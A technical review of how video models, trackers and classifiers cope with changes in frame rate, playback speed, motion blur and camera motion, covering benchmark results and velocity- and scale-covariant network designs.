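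Both studies measure how well models detect speed. They don't test whether a model that recognises actions or answers questions stays accurate when the speed changes. Software could use an estimated speed to resample a video before passing it to such a model, but if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, resampling could make a normal-speed video unfamiliar to the model.

### Generated motion is often too slow

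Gao and colleagues used their predictor to check the timing of video generators. They wrote 100 prompts that described movement but didn't mention slow motion or any other change of speed. The table shows some results. The slowdown is the estimated physical frame rate divided by the file's frame rate. The last column is the standard deviation across a generator's videos, as a percentage of its average.

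| Generator | Frame rate of file | Estimated physical frame rate | Slowdown | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 24 | 26.3 | 1.10 | 38% |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 36.2 | 1.21 | 29% |
| Kling o3 | 24 | 30.0 | 1.25 | 34% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 24 | 35.8 | 1.49 | 33% |
| LTX-Video | 24 | 46.5 | 1.94 | 33% |

Gao and colleagues tested 17 configurations, and all of them produced motion that was too slow on average. They blame training collections that mix normal video, slow motion and time-lapse without labelling the speed. They suggest that LTX-Video might only need a higher frame rate in its files. That would correct the average, but with a variation of 33%, many individual videos would still be too fast or too slow.

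These figures depend on a predictor trained on real videos, and a generated video has no true frame rate to check them against. A user study gives some independent support, since people in 1,490 comparisons preferred videos that the researchers had retimed using the predictor's estimates. The fitted preference scores imply that people would choose a retimed video over the original about 70% of the time. The study didn't test speeding up all the videos by the same amount, so it doesn't show how much the individual estimates contributed.

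### Generating video at a chosen speed

Asking for "slow motion" in a prompt gives little control over speed. When Wu, Luo and colleagues prompted the generator Wan 2.1 for slow and ultra-slow motion, the two produced similar amounts of movement, so they trained the model further with an explicit speed setting. The setting has ten levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from hundredfold slow motion to normal speed, so each level covers a factor of about 1.6.

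The training data came from SloMo-44K, a collection of 44,632 slow-motion clips with 18 million frames. The researchers gathered the videos online, split them where their detector found a change in speed, and used their speed estimator to label each clip's speed. After training, the amount of movement in the generated videos followed the speed setting.

Training on real slow-motion recordings from SloMo-44K worked better than training on ordinary videos slowed down by software. The Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones, was 1,267 for the original Wan 2.1, 1,114 after training on SloMo-44K and 1,393 after training on the artificially slowed videos. The artificial slow motion was therefore worse than no extra training, and it made the generated motion stutter. The comparison used only 48 examples, all from the test portion of SloMo-44K, which favours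 the generator trained on that collection.

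## Tracking and recognition when the camera or object moves fast

A tracker has to find each object again in every new frame of a video, so it depends more directly on frame spacing than an action classifier, which can often rely on the background. Fast movement also blurs objects within each frame, which can affect even a model that receives a single image.

A pedestrian who crosses the image at 150 pixels per second moves 5 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second, and an exposure of 1/60 of a second produces 2.5 pixels of blur. Doubling the frame rate halves the displacement, but it reduces the blur only if the exposure is also shorter. Most tracker tests lower the frame rate by deleting frames, so they measure the effect of displacement but not of blur.

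### How trackers link detections

Most trackers run a detector on each frame and then link the resulting boxes into tracks. The simplest cue for a link is overlap, calculated as in detection scoring. If a box w pixels wide moves d pixels sideways without changing size, its old and new positions overlap by

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

until d reaches w, and by zero after that. The table applies this to a pedestrian 60 pixels wide. In the last two columns the pedestrian stands still while a camera with f = 1,000 turns at 30 degrees a second.

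| Frame rate | Displacement, walking | Overlap | Displacement, camera turning | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 px | 0.85 | 17.5 px | 0.55 |
| 10 | 15 px | 0.60 | 52 px | 0.07 |
| 5 | 30 px | 0.33 | 105 px | 0 |
| 3 | 50 px | 0.09 | 175 px | 0 |
| 2 | 75 px | 0 | 262 px | 0 |

The walking pedestrian's boxes in consecutive frames stop overlapping when the frame rate drops to 2.5 frames a second, or to 8.7 with the turning camera. Turning shifts near and distant objects by the same number of pixels, so small objects lose their overlap first. At 30 frames a second, a car 90 pixels wide has an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.67, but the same car four times as far away has an overlap of 0.13.

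*BeeWhere* (2026) describes bumblebee colonies filmed at 4.5 frames a second. At that rate, a fast bee's position in one frame may not overlap its position in the next.

A tracker can compensate by predicting where each box will go. Many use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and velocity, predicts its next position, and corrects the estimates after each match. For an object that moves steadily, this restores the overlap at any frame rate. Prediction is harder when the velocity changes. If a tracker repeats the last displacement, a constant acceleration a causes an error of aΔt², where Δt is the time between frames, so cutting the frame rate to a third multiplies the error by nine. For a dancer who accelerates at 600 pixels per second squared, the prediction is off by less than a pixel at 30 frames per second, by 6 pixels at 10 frames per second, and by 67 pixels at 3.

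The third cue is appearance. A network turns the pixels in each box into a list of numbers, and the tracker links boxes with similar lists, however far apart the boxes are. This works poorly when people are dressed alike. Liu, Wu and Fu (2023) point out in *Collaborative Tracking Learning for Frame-Rate-Insensitive Multi-Object Tracking* that low frame rates also weaken this cue, because a person's pose and visible side change more between widely spaced frames.

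The best balance between cues depends on the video. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the settings of a tracker called GHOST, whose developers set the balance separately for each dataset. Motion gets 80% of the weight in dense pedestrian crowds, but 40% in driving videos with a low frame rate and in dance videos. A tracker tuned for one frame rate may therefore rely on the wrong cue at another.

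### A score for detection and linking

A tracker can find every person and still confuse their identities. Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA), which *HOTA* (2020) introduced, counts both kinds of error. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c} A(c)}{TP+FN+FP}}, \qquad A(c) = \frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c)+FNA(c)+FPA(c)}$$

TP is the number of predicted boxes that match a true box with an overlap of at least α, FN is the number of missed objects, and FP is the number of false boxes. The sum runs over the matches c. For each match, TPA is the number of boxes that link the same person to the same predicted identity. FNA is the number of that person's other appearances, which the tracker missed or gave another identity, and FPA is the number of boxes with the same predicted identity that don't belong to that person. The final score is the average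 over 19 values of α from 0.05 to 0.95, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose one person is visible in ten frames and the detector finds them every time. If the tracker switches to a new identity halfway through, A is 5/10 for every match and HOTA is √0.5, or 71%. If it starts a new identity in every frame, A is 1/10 and HOTA is 32%. At each α, HOTA is also the geometric mean of a detection score, TP/(TP+FN+FP), and an association score, the average of A.

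### Removing frames from pedestrian videos

Early tests of low frame rates used MOT17, a collection of street videos with pedestrians. *Tracking without bells and whistles* (Bergmann, Meinhardt and Leal-Taixe, 2019) introduced Tracktor, a tracker with almost no linking step. It places each person's old box on the new frame and lets the detector adjust the box to fit, as it would adjust any rough first guess. This requires the old box to still cover part of the person.

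Bergmann and colleagues removed frames from five videos recorded at 30 frames a second. Tracktor performed fairly well down to about 5 frames a second, and below that it mainly lost track of identities. They note that pedestrians in MOT17 mostly move slowly, so faster objects would need a higher frame rate.

*Multiple Object Tracking from appearance by hierarchically clustering tracklets* (Girbau, Marqués and Satoh, 2022) tested trackers on video reduced to as few as one frame in 30. At that rate, the paper's tracker, FCG, which links mainly by appearance, had a HOTA of 62.1. Trackformer, a transformer, scored 50.3, and BYTE, which links mainly by overlap and predicted motion, scored 44.6. On MOT17's test videos at the normal frame rate, BYTE scored slightly higher than FCG, 63.1 to 62.6.

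Appearance may not explain the whole gap. FCG groups boxes across the entire video before finalizing tracks, so it can use later frames, while the other two work frame by frame. The low-rate scores also come from MOT17's training videos, which FCG's detector was trained on, so all of these scores would probably be lower on new footage.

### Trackers for low frame rates

Trackformer is one of a family of trackers that link by query. A query is a list of numbers that represents one tracked person. The network compares the query with the features of the new frame, then outputs the person's new box and an updated query. The search can extend well beyond the old box, so the old and new boxes don't have to overlap.

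Liu, Wu and Fu's tracker, ColTrack, keeps up to three queries for each person, taken from different past frames. Extra modules between the network's layers let these queries exchange information, and the training penalises any query that fails to find the person in the current frame. Because the time gap to the current frame differs between queries, the network effectively trains at several frame rates at once.

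Liu and colleagues compared trackers on MOT17 and on DanceTrack, which shows groups of similarly dressed dancers. The table gives HOTA on validation videos with all frames and with one frame in ten. The two baseline versions share the same image features and differ mainly in how they link objects across frames.

| Tracker | MOT17, all frames | One in 10 | DanceTrack, all frames | One in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
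| FairMOT | 56.9 | 51.1 | 37.6 | 23.4 |
| ByteTrack | 67.5 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 29.4 |
| OC-SORT | 66.1 | 56.1 | 52.2 | 30.3 |
| MOTR (queries) | 62.1 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 47.3 |
| Baseline with ByteTrack's linking | 65.2 | 55.9 | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| Baseline with one query per person | 64.9 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| ColTrack | 65.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Most of the robustness comes from using queries to link objects across frames. On DanceTrack, the baseline loses 19.0 points when it links objects with ByteTrack's method and 2.8 when it uses queries. ColTrack's additions raise the score by another 3.3 points on MOT17 and 0.9 on DanceTrack when the tracker processes one frame in ten.

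These comparisons may understate the effect of frame rate. When only one frame in six was kept, ColTrack's score on DanceTrack rose from 57.9 to 61.9, although the dancers moved six times as far between frames. Removing frames also leaves fewer to score. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* that this can inflate results, so they scored the same frames at every frame rate.

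Another approach, frame-rate-agnostic training, gives the tracker information about the frame rate. Liu and colleagues describe a tracker, FraMOT, that uses this information in its linking module. FraMOT also trains on tracking patterns like those that occur in use, which narrows the gap between training and operation. The patterns need regular updates, which slow training considerably. Liu and colleagues also argue that the frame rate is only a coarse guide for linking.

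### Where current trackers fail

In February 2026, Anderson and colleagues tested a version of Sparse4D, which combines footage from several fixed cameras to track objects in three dimensions, in a computer-generated warehouse. The last column gives the average time the tracker kept an object's identity without a break in a five-minute video.

| Frames a second | HOTA | Detection | Association | Unbroken identity |
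|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 252 s |
| 3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 269 s |
| 2 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 199 s |
| 1 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 157 s |

Tracking performance does not drop down to 3 frames a second, and below that the entire loss comes from associating detections between frames. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 0.47 metres between frames at 3 frames a second and 0.7 metres at 2. A person is roughly half a metre wide, so performance starts to fall at about the frame rate where a person's successive positions stop overlapping.

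The team also tried a version trained on videos at rates from 1 to 30 frames a second. Without further training, it did much better than the original on WILDTRACK, real footage of pedestrians at 2 frames a second. But its training videos also varied more in appearance, so the gain can't be credited to frame rate alone.

Overlap remains part of new designs. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PI-MOT*, introduced a query-based tracker in November 2026 that scores 70.7 on DanceTrack's test videos, close to the 72.6 that Liu and colleagues reported for ColTrack. To the learned similarity between a track and a detection, it adds the term

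$$-\frac{(1-\mathrm{IoU})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ sets the strength. This favours detections near the old position. If a person has moved so far that the boxes don't overlap, the term is the same for that person as for everyone else at a distance, and it no longer helps. If someone else has stepped into the old position, it favours the wrong person, and the learned similarity has to outweigh it.

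High frame rates mainly benefit trackers that use motion. *MaST* (2026) compares two small single-object trackers. MaST-tiny uses a motion estimate to choose which parts of the image to process, while OSTrack-Tiny relies on appearance. When the frame rate rose from 30 to 240 frames a second, MaST-tiny's success score improved by 2.5 points and OSTrack-Tiny's by 0.7.

### When the camera moves

Camera movement shifts every bounding box at once, so a tracker can correct for much of it with one estimate of the camera's motion. Bergmann and colleagues aligned each frame with the previous one and moved the old boxes to match. On MOT17, this reduced identity switches from 1,747 to 458, and also matching lost people by appearance reduced them to 326. They treated every moving camera as if it only turned, which was reasonable because the cameras moved slowly. When a camera travels quickly, near objects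 shift more than distant ones in the image, and no single shift can correct both.

Optical flow handles such differences by estimating a separate movement for each point in the image. The usual method compares small patches in one frame with patches in the next, but only within a limited search area, which a fast object can leave. Qin and colleagues adapted a solution from optical flow for their tracker, GeneralTrack, which searches at four levels of detail. The search extends 32 pixels in each direction at the finest level, and this distance doubles at each coarser level, up to 256 pixels. The image shifted by about 256 pixels between frames in Handa, Newcombe and colleagues' simulation of a hand-held camera at 20 frames a second.

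They tested it on BDD100K, a large set of videos recorded from cars.

| Version | All frames | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralTrack | 63.4 | 62.4 | 57.8 |
| Without the coarser levels | 63.1 | 61.7 | 55.8 |

The coarser levels help more as the frame rate falls, but only by 2 points at a quarter of the frames, where the full tracker still loses 5.6 points.

Such losses occur even with perfect detection. Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking*, tracked cars with lidar, which measures distance with a laser and so has no photographic motion blur. They gave the tracker the cars' true positions in some frames and let it predict the rest. HOTA fell from 98.0 with every frame to 90.3 with half of them, 72.8 with a quarter and 56.7 with a tenth. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because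 a car that first appears in a skipped frame stays undetected until the next processed one.

*Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) varied the time between frames from 0.04 to 6 seconds to imitate different flying speeds. Its method stayed stable across this range, while competing methods did best at intervals of about one second and got noticeably worse at longer ones. In *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) use a tracker that learns to link vehicles by training on single labelled frames, so it doesn't depend on a particular frame rate.

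A single point is harder to follow than a whole object because it has less visual detail to match and no width to overlap. *TAPFormer* (2026) compares CoTracker3, which uses ordinary frames, with a tracker that also uses data from an event camera. The score reflects how long each tracker keeps a point within a fixed error.

| Frames a second | 75 | 37.5 | 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
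| CoTracker3 | 83.9 | 74.9 | 51.2 | 32.4 | 20.7 | 13.2 |
| TAPFormer | 85.1 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 75.8 |

The event camera also records movement between frames, which probably explains most of TAPFormer's stability, but the tracker's training may have contributed too. The training images ran at 12 frames a second, with point positions labelled 48 times a second, so the training had already covered low frame rates like those in the test. The frame-rate comparison did not include a version of TAPFormer without the event camera, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

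Visual odometry estimates a camera's path from its images, often by matching points between frames. CoTracker3's decline therefore suggests that odometry from frames alone becomes difficult at low frame rates or high speeds. It doesn't show how large the errors in the path would be, because an odometry system needs only enough correct matches and can discard those that disagree with the rest.

### Predictions that change between neighbouring frames

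Even in slow video, a classifier's answers can change from frame to frame. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos in two collections, and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. They counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame in the set correctly. Across more than 45 models, this lowered accuracy by a median of 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other.

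The measure is strict, since a classifier that made random errors on 1% of frames would fail on 18% of 20-frame sets. An earlier study that used a less strict measure found a loss of only about 3% over the same time span.

Most of these losses occur between frames that look nearly identical to people, so fast movement has little to do with them. Human reviewers had removed 19% of the frame pairs, either because the frames differed by significant motion, blur or background, or because the labels were wrong. Including the removed pairs increased the loss for one ResNet-152 from 14.6 to 16.2 points on the first collection and from 8.2 to 10.0 on the second.

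Shankar and colleagues found that detectors' average precision also fell by a median of 14 points on the worst neighbouring frame. It still fell by 11 to 12 points when they ignored the labels and scored only the positions of the boxes. A tracker that links boxes by overlap would receive unstable boxes even from a slow scene.

Training on images with Gaussian blur didn't help. A ResNet-50 trained this way lost 15.2 points on the first collection and 15.7 on the second, compared with 15.0 and 13.2 for a standard ResNet-50. However, Gaussian blur spreads equally in all directions, while motion blur follows the direction of movement.

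*TAPFormer* tests tracking under conditions closer to real motion blur. It trains on computer-generated scenes with realistic motion blur and extra high-speed examples. On real recordings that include fast motion and poor light, the version without an event camera located 54.5% of visible points accurately, averaged over several error thresholds, compared with 53.2% for CoTracker3. The full version, with the event camera, located 69.9%. Training on blurred frames seems to have improved accuracy only a little, although the two frame-only trackers also differ in design.

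### Shorter exposures

Shortening the exposure can reduce blur, but it makes the picture darker or noisier. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) measured how camera settings affect 52 models in *SNAP*. They took 37,558 photos of objects such as cups and keyboards, varying the shutter speed from 1/4,000 of a second to 30 seconds, as well as the aperture and the sensor's sensitivity to light.

SNAP contains no movement. The camera stood on a tripod, and the researchers chose inanimate objects to avoid motion blur. A 30-second exposure of a cup is as sharp as a short one, so the benchmark measures only the effects of brightness and noise.

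Shortening the exposure from 1/60 to 1/240 of a second cuts both motion blur and light to a quarter, a loss of two stops of light. Classifiers in SNAP did best within two stops of the ideal exposure and worse on darker or brighter photos. Detectors' scores declined even within that range.

Raising the sensor's sensitivity or opening the aperture can restore the brightness, but models may still respond differently. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photos of the same scene that had equal exposure and looked almost the same but were taken with different settings. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of these groups.

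## Networks built to handle unseen speeds

Training on clips with random temporal strides prepares a video network for the speeds in those clips. The alternative is to build the response to speed changes into the network's filters or memory, as scale channels do for size changes. The mathematics of this approach is well developed, but the experiments use simulated shapes, moving digits, small clips with artificial camera motion and computer-generated rooms. In the most direct tests, networks handled velocities absent from their training data, provided the designer had included those velocities in the network.

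### Faster events and moving cameras

Temporal scaling makes everything in a video happen faster or slower. It leaves positions alone and multiplies time by a factor:

$$x' = x, \qquad t' = S_t\,t$$

With S_t = ½, every event takes half as long. A Galilean transformation shows the same scene from a steadily moving camera:

$$x' = x - ut, \qquad t' = t$$

Here u is the camera's velocity across the image. Some papers write x + ut, which only reverses the sign of u.

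Suppose a pedestrian walks past a lamp post at 5 pixels per frame and waves a hand once every 30 frames. The table shows what each transformation does to the video.

| Video | Pedestrian, per frame | Lamp post, per frame | One wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 px | 0 px | 30 frames |
| Twice as fast (S_t = ½) | 10 px | 0 px | 15 frames |
| Camera follows the pedestrian (u = 5) | 0 px | −5 px | 30 frames |

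Temporal scaling multiplies every velocity by the same factor, so the stationary lamp post stays still. The Galilean transformation subtracts the same velocity from everything and does not change the timing of the wave. Camera movement cannot turn the first row into the second.

A filter with a fixed pattern in space and time is not equivariant to changes in video speed or to camera motion. For example, a three-frame filter that matches a dot moving one pixel per frame responds only a third as strongly when the video runs twice as fast, or when the camera follows the dot so that it stays still in the frame.

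### Filters that move with the image

Lindeberg's theory replaces the single filter with a family whose members differ in size, duration and velocity. For one spatial dimension, the basic filter is

$$T(x,t) = g(x - vt;\, s)\; h(t;\, \tau)$$

where g is a Gaussian blur with variance s, h is a weighting over time with variance τ, and v is the filter's velocity. With v = 0, the filter averages the same place over several frames, which smears anything that moves. With v = 5, the centre of the blur moves 5 pixels per frame, so the filter follows the pedestrian and smears the lamp post.

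The rule for a moving camera takes one substitution. Since x = x′ + ut,

$$g(x - vt) = g(x' + ut - vt) = g\big(x' - (v-u)\,t\big)$$

In the new video, the same filter has velocity v′ = v − u. *Time-causal and time-recursive spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2015) states the result as an equality between the two filtered videos, L and L′:

$$L'(x', t';\, s, \tau, v') = L(x, t;\, s, \tau, v), \qquad v' = v - u$$

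When the camera follows the pedestrian, the filter with velocity 0 gives the response that the filter with velocity 5 gave before. A set in which every filter has velocity 0 lacks the velocity-5 filter needed for this match. Lindeberg points out that these velocity-0 filters, which multiply a fixed spatial pattern by a fixed weighting over time, are therefore not covariant under Galilean transformations.

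The full rule also covers changes of size and playback speed. Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, gives it for x′ = S_x(x + ut) and t′ = S_t t. Leaving out changes of viewing direction, it is

$$s' = S_x^2\, s, \qquad \tau' = S_t^2\, \tau, \qquad v' = \frac{S_x}{S_t}\,(v + u)$$

If a video plays at half speed, the matching filter lasts twice as long and moves half as fast. If a pedestrian is half as far away, the filter is twice as wide and moves twice as fast. The rule holds for small image patches where the geometry changes slowly, and Lindeberg excludes places where one object hides another.

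Filters that detect change need one more step. An ordinary time derivative responds to anything that moves past a pixel. The velocity-adapted derivative

$$\partial_{\bar t} = \partial_t + v\,\partial_x$$

measures change along a moving path, and it is zero for a rigid pattern that moves at exactly v. Slowing the video by S_t divides this derivative by S_t, according to *Unified theory for joint covariance properties under geometric image transformations* (2023). Multiplying it by the filter's duration cancels the change, just as the factors of σ do in Gaussian derivative networks for images.

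### Filters that use only past frames

A Gaussian weighting over time extends in both directions, so the filter needs future frames. That works for recorded video but not for a live camera. For real-time use, Lindeberg builds h from leaky integrators. Each one keeps a running average in which a frame from t ago has the weight

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\,e^{-t/\mu}$$

so it needs to store only one value per pixel. The output of each integrator goes into the next. For a filter with a total standard deviation σ_t, the time constants are

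$$\mu_k = c^{-k}\sqrt{c^2-1}\;\sigma_t, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

where c is the ratio between neighbouring time scales, often √2 or 2. The series is infinite, but in practice the slowest four to eight integrators are often enough.

With c = 2 and σ_t = 4 frames, the time constants are 3.46, 1.73, 0.87 and so on. With σ_t = 8 they are 6.93, 3.46, 1.73 and so on. The slower filter is therefore the faster one followed by a single extra integrator, and one chain can produce outputs with durations of 4, 8 and 16 frames. If an event slows down by a factor of 2, its response moves from the 4-frame output to the 8-frame output. If it slows down by a factor of 1.5, the matching output would have a duration of 6 frames, which the chain doesn't produce. Covariance is therefore exact only when S_t is a power of c.

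Closer spacing would allow more factors, but it would also delay the response. The average delay of the filter is the sum of its time constants,

$$\sum_k \mu_k = \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{c+1}{c-1}}$$

which is 1.7σ_t for c = 2, 2.4σ_t for c = √2 and 6.4σ_t for c = 1.05. As c approaches 1, the delay grows without limit. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) gives longer delays as a reason not to require a continuous range of time scales in a system that can't access the future.

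### Evidence from neurons and simulated event cameras

Much of the evidence for this theory concerns animal vision. Lindeberg reports that the filters resemble those physiologists have recorded in the visual cortex of higher mammals, and that the predicted range of preferred speeds is consistent with 1986 measurements in monkeys. *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2025) still treats Galilean covariance in the visual cortex as a working hypothesis. Even a close match to neurons wouldn't show that a network with these filters classifies video more accurately.

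Computer vision researchers have also used the filters to compute features for video recognition, in studies from 2003 to 2008 listed in *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2012). Pedersen, Conradt and Lindeberg (2025) tested part of the theory in deep learning. In *Covariant spatio-temporal receptive fields for spiking neural networks*, they trained three-layer networks to locate shapes that varied in size or speed in simulated event-camera recordings. Some networks started from the theory's filters and others from random values.

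Starting a network of leaky integrators from the theory's filters improved its accuracy by 42.4% in the size test, to an average error of 1.13 pixels. Doing the same with a spiking network, whose units send a pulse when their stored value crosses a threshold, improved accuracy by 20.3% in the size test and 15.1% in the speed test.

The experiment by Pedersen and colleagues is weak evidence about unseen speeds. Training could change the filters after initialisation, so nothing enforced covariance. When accuracy was measured at each speed separately, the networks initialised from the theory were only slightly less sensitive to speed than the others. Batch normalisation also narrowed the gap between the two initialisations, which suggests part of the benefit came from better-scaled values. Every filter had a velocity of zero, so the experiment didn't test the Galilean rule.

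### Why a recurrent network lags behind

The Galilean case has had a more direct test in recurrent networks, which process one frame at a time. Such a network stores information from earlier frames in a hidden state, a set of feature maps that it updates at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W * h_t + U * f_t)$$

Here f_t is the current frame, and W and U are learned filters. If the whole video shifts by 10 pixels, the hidden state shifts by 10 pixels too. *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* (Keller, 2025) proves that this equivariance doesn't extend to steady motion.

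The simplest example is a network that just adds each frame to its hidden state. After three frames of a still dot, the state is 3 at the dot's position. If the dot moves one pixel per frame, the state is 1 at each of three neighbouring positions. Shifting the first state can't produce the second. The stored pattern stays in place while the dot moves, so new evidence about the dot doesn't add to the old.

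The only exceptions are networks whose filters have the same weight everywhere, and their output contains no information about position. A network that processes each frame separately avoids the lag but has no memory. Keller argues that the same example rules out most other sequence models, including transformers.

### Velocity channels

Keller's solution, the flow equivariant recurrent neural network, keeps several copies of the hidden state and moves each at its own velocity. The update for the channel with velocity v is

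$$h_{t+1}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_v[W * h_t(v)] + U * f_t\big)$$

where M_v shifts the map by v pixels. All channels receive the same frame and share the same filters, so they add no parameters. The table shows the adding network after three frames, with channels for −1, 0 and +1 pixel per frame. The dot starts at position 0.

| Channel | Dot stays still | Dot moves 1 px right per frame |
|---|---|---|
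| −1 | 1 at −2, −1 and 0 | 1 at −2, 0 and 2 |
| 0 | 3 at 0 | 1 at 0, 1 and 2 |
| +1 | 1 at 0, 1 and 2 | 3 at 2 |

The +1 channel moves with the dot and accumulates its full value, as the 0 channel does for a still dot. The pattern in the −1 channel for the still dot also reappears in the 0 channel for the moving one, two pixels to the right. For an input that moves at velocity w, the general rule is

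$$h_t^{\text{moving}}(v) = M_w^{\,t-1}\, h_t^{\text{still}}(v - w)$$

so motion shifts the pattern across the image and also from one channel to another. This is Lindeberg's rule applied to memory, because only the velocity of the channel relative to the input matters. Taking the largest value across channels then removes most of the effect of velocity.

The match fails at the ends of the range. When the dot moves right, the pattern from the +1 channel should move to a +2 channel, which this network doesn't have. Scale channels have the same problem with very large and small objects. Keller mostly used filters that don't mix velocity channels, to stop such errors from spreading.

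### Trained and untrained velocities

The main experiments use videos of two handwritten digits, each with its own constant velocity. The network receives ten frames and predicts the next ten. Velocities are whole numbers of pixels per frame in each direction, or multiples of 10 degrees per frame for rotating digits. The table gives the mean squared error when the training and test velocities cover the same range.

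| Network | Shifts up to 2 px | Rotations up to 40° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent | 0.0081 | 0.0040 |
| Velocity channels for half the range | 0.00053 | 0.0013 |
| Velocity channels for the full range | 0.00015 | 0.00061 |

The ordinary network was trained on every test velocity, yet its error on shifting digits is 54 times that of the network with a full set of channels. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the ordinary network's recurrent filter is 3 pixels wide and can move a stored pattern by at most one pixel per frame, while some digits moved by two. For object size, by contrast, augmentation worked almost as well as scale channels within the trained range.

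Keller trained networks on shifts of up to 1 pixel per frame and tested them on shifts of up to 2, so 16 of the 25 test velocities were new. The network with channels for all 25 predicted the new velocities almost perfectly, while the ordinary network failed outside its training range. Results were similar for rotation with channels for up to 40 degrees per frame, although the paper gives the training range as 20 degrees in one place and 10 in another. This kind of network generalises only to velocities for which it has a channel.

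Keller also tested on real video with artificial camera motion. The KTH dataset has 2,391 clips of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, clapping or waving in front of a fixed camera. Keller reduced the clips to 16 frames of 32 × 32 pixels and shifted each clip steadily by up to 2 pixels per frame, in both training and testing.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3D convolutional | 62.6% |
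| Recurrent, 25 channels with learned movement | 63.9% |
| Ordinary recurrent | 66.5% |
| Velocity channels up to 1 px | 69.8% |
| Velocity channels up to 2 px | 71.6% |

The network in the second row serves as a control. It has as many channels as the one in the last row, but it has to learn how to move each of them with a filter 5 pixels wide. Such a filter could reproduce every shift in the test, so neither the extra memory nor the reach of the filter explains the benefit of built-in motion. The evidence is still thin, because accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points between the three training runs of each network and the test set contains only five people.

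Velocity channels also did better than the alternatives when the test clips moved faster than the training clips, although the channels' accuracy fell. Keller attributes the drop to the missing channels at the ends of the range.

These channels handle steady motion but not temporal scaling. At a third of the frame rate, a faster channel can still follow the pedestrian, but a wave of the hand takes 10 frames instead of 30, and no constant shift corrects for that. A network for unfamiliar frame rates would need several time scales as well as several velocities. Pedersen and colleagues varied the time scale and kept the velocity at zero, while Keller varied the velocity and kept the time scale fixed.

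### When the camera's motion is known

A robot's latest movement is usually known, so its network doesn't need a separate channel for every possible camera velocity. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a world model, a network that predicts future frames from past frames and the agent's actions. If the camera moves by a_t pixels, the model shifts the channel for velocity v by v − a_t instead of v. For example, if the camera moves 3 pixels to the right, the channel for objects that move 1 pixel to the right shifts by 1 − 3 = −2 pixels.

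The hidden state covers more of the world than the camera's view. Stored objects outside the view keep moving at their channel's velocity, so the model can predict where they will be when the camera turns back.

In the two-dimensional test, digits drift across a canvas larger than the camera's view while the camera makes random moves. The three-dimensional test uses a simulated room in which coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. The table gives the mean squared error over predictions of different lengths. The last row shows results for a video generator that also receives the actions.

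| Model | Digits, 20 frames | Digits, 150 | Room, 70 frames | Room, 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| No velocity channels | 0.0041 | 0.0334 | 0.0076 | 0.0096 |
| Neither channels nor camera motion | 0.1233 | 0.1333 | 0.0096 | 0.0126 |
| Diffusion transformer | 0.1448 | 0.2111 | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |

On the digits, most of the benefit came from shifting the memory to match the camera's motion. Supplying the action as an ordinary input hardly helped, with an error of 0.1125 at 20 frames, so the network didn't learn to make the shift by itself. In the room, the velocity channels mattered more. These experiments measure how long predictions stay accurate but don't test velocities outside the training range.

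### Depth, image edges and cost

No single Galilean transformation can describe the image motion when a camera moves sideways past objects at different distances. Separate velocity channels can follow separate objects, as they did with the two digits, but an approaching object also grows in the image, which a shift cannot reproduce.

Lillemark and colleagues avoid the problem in the simulated room by storing the memory as a map from above, where the agent's movement shifts every object by the same distance, however far away the object is. The encoder then has the difficult task of placing objects on the map correctly from a first-person view. Its equivariance isn't built in. The researchers measured it by reading block positions from the memory, and the average error fell from 6.96 map units before training to 0.22 afterwards. The agent could only turn left, turn right, move forward or stay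 still, and the model always received the exact action. A real camera can turn by any angle, and its motion sensor readings contain errors.

The digit and KTH videos also wrap around, so whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left and nothing new appears. When a real camera turns, one side of the image fills with new content, and the memory has nothing stored for it.

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of velocities. A network with a channel for every whole-pixel velocity from −N to N along both axes needs (2N + 1)² copies of the hidden state. In the digit network, one copy holds about 100,000 values, so the 25 copies needed for N = 2 hold about 2.5 million.

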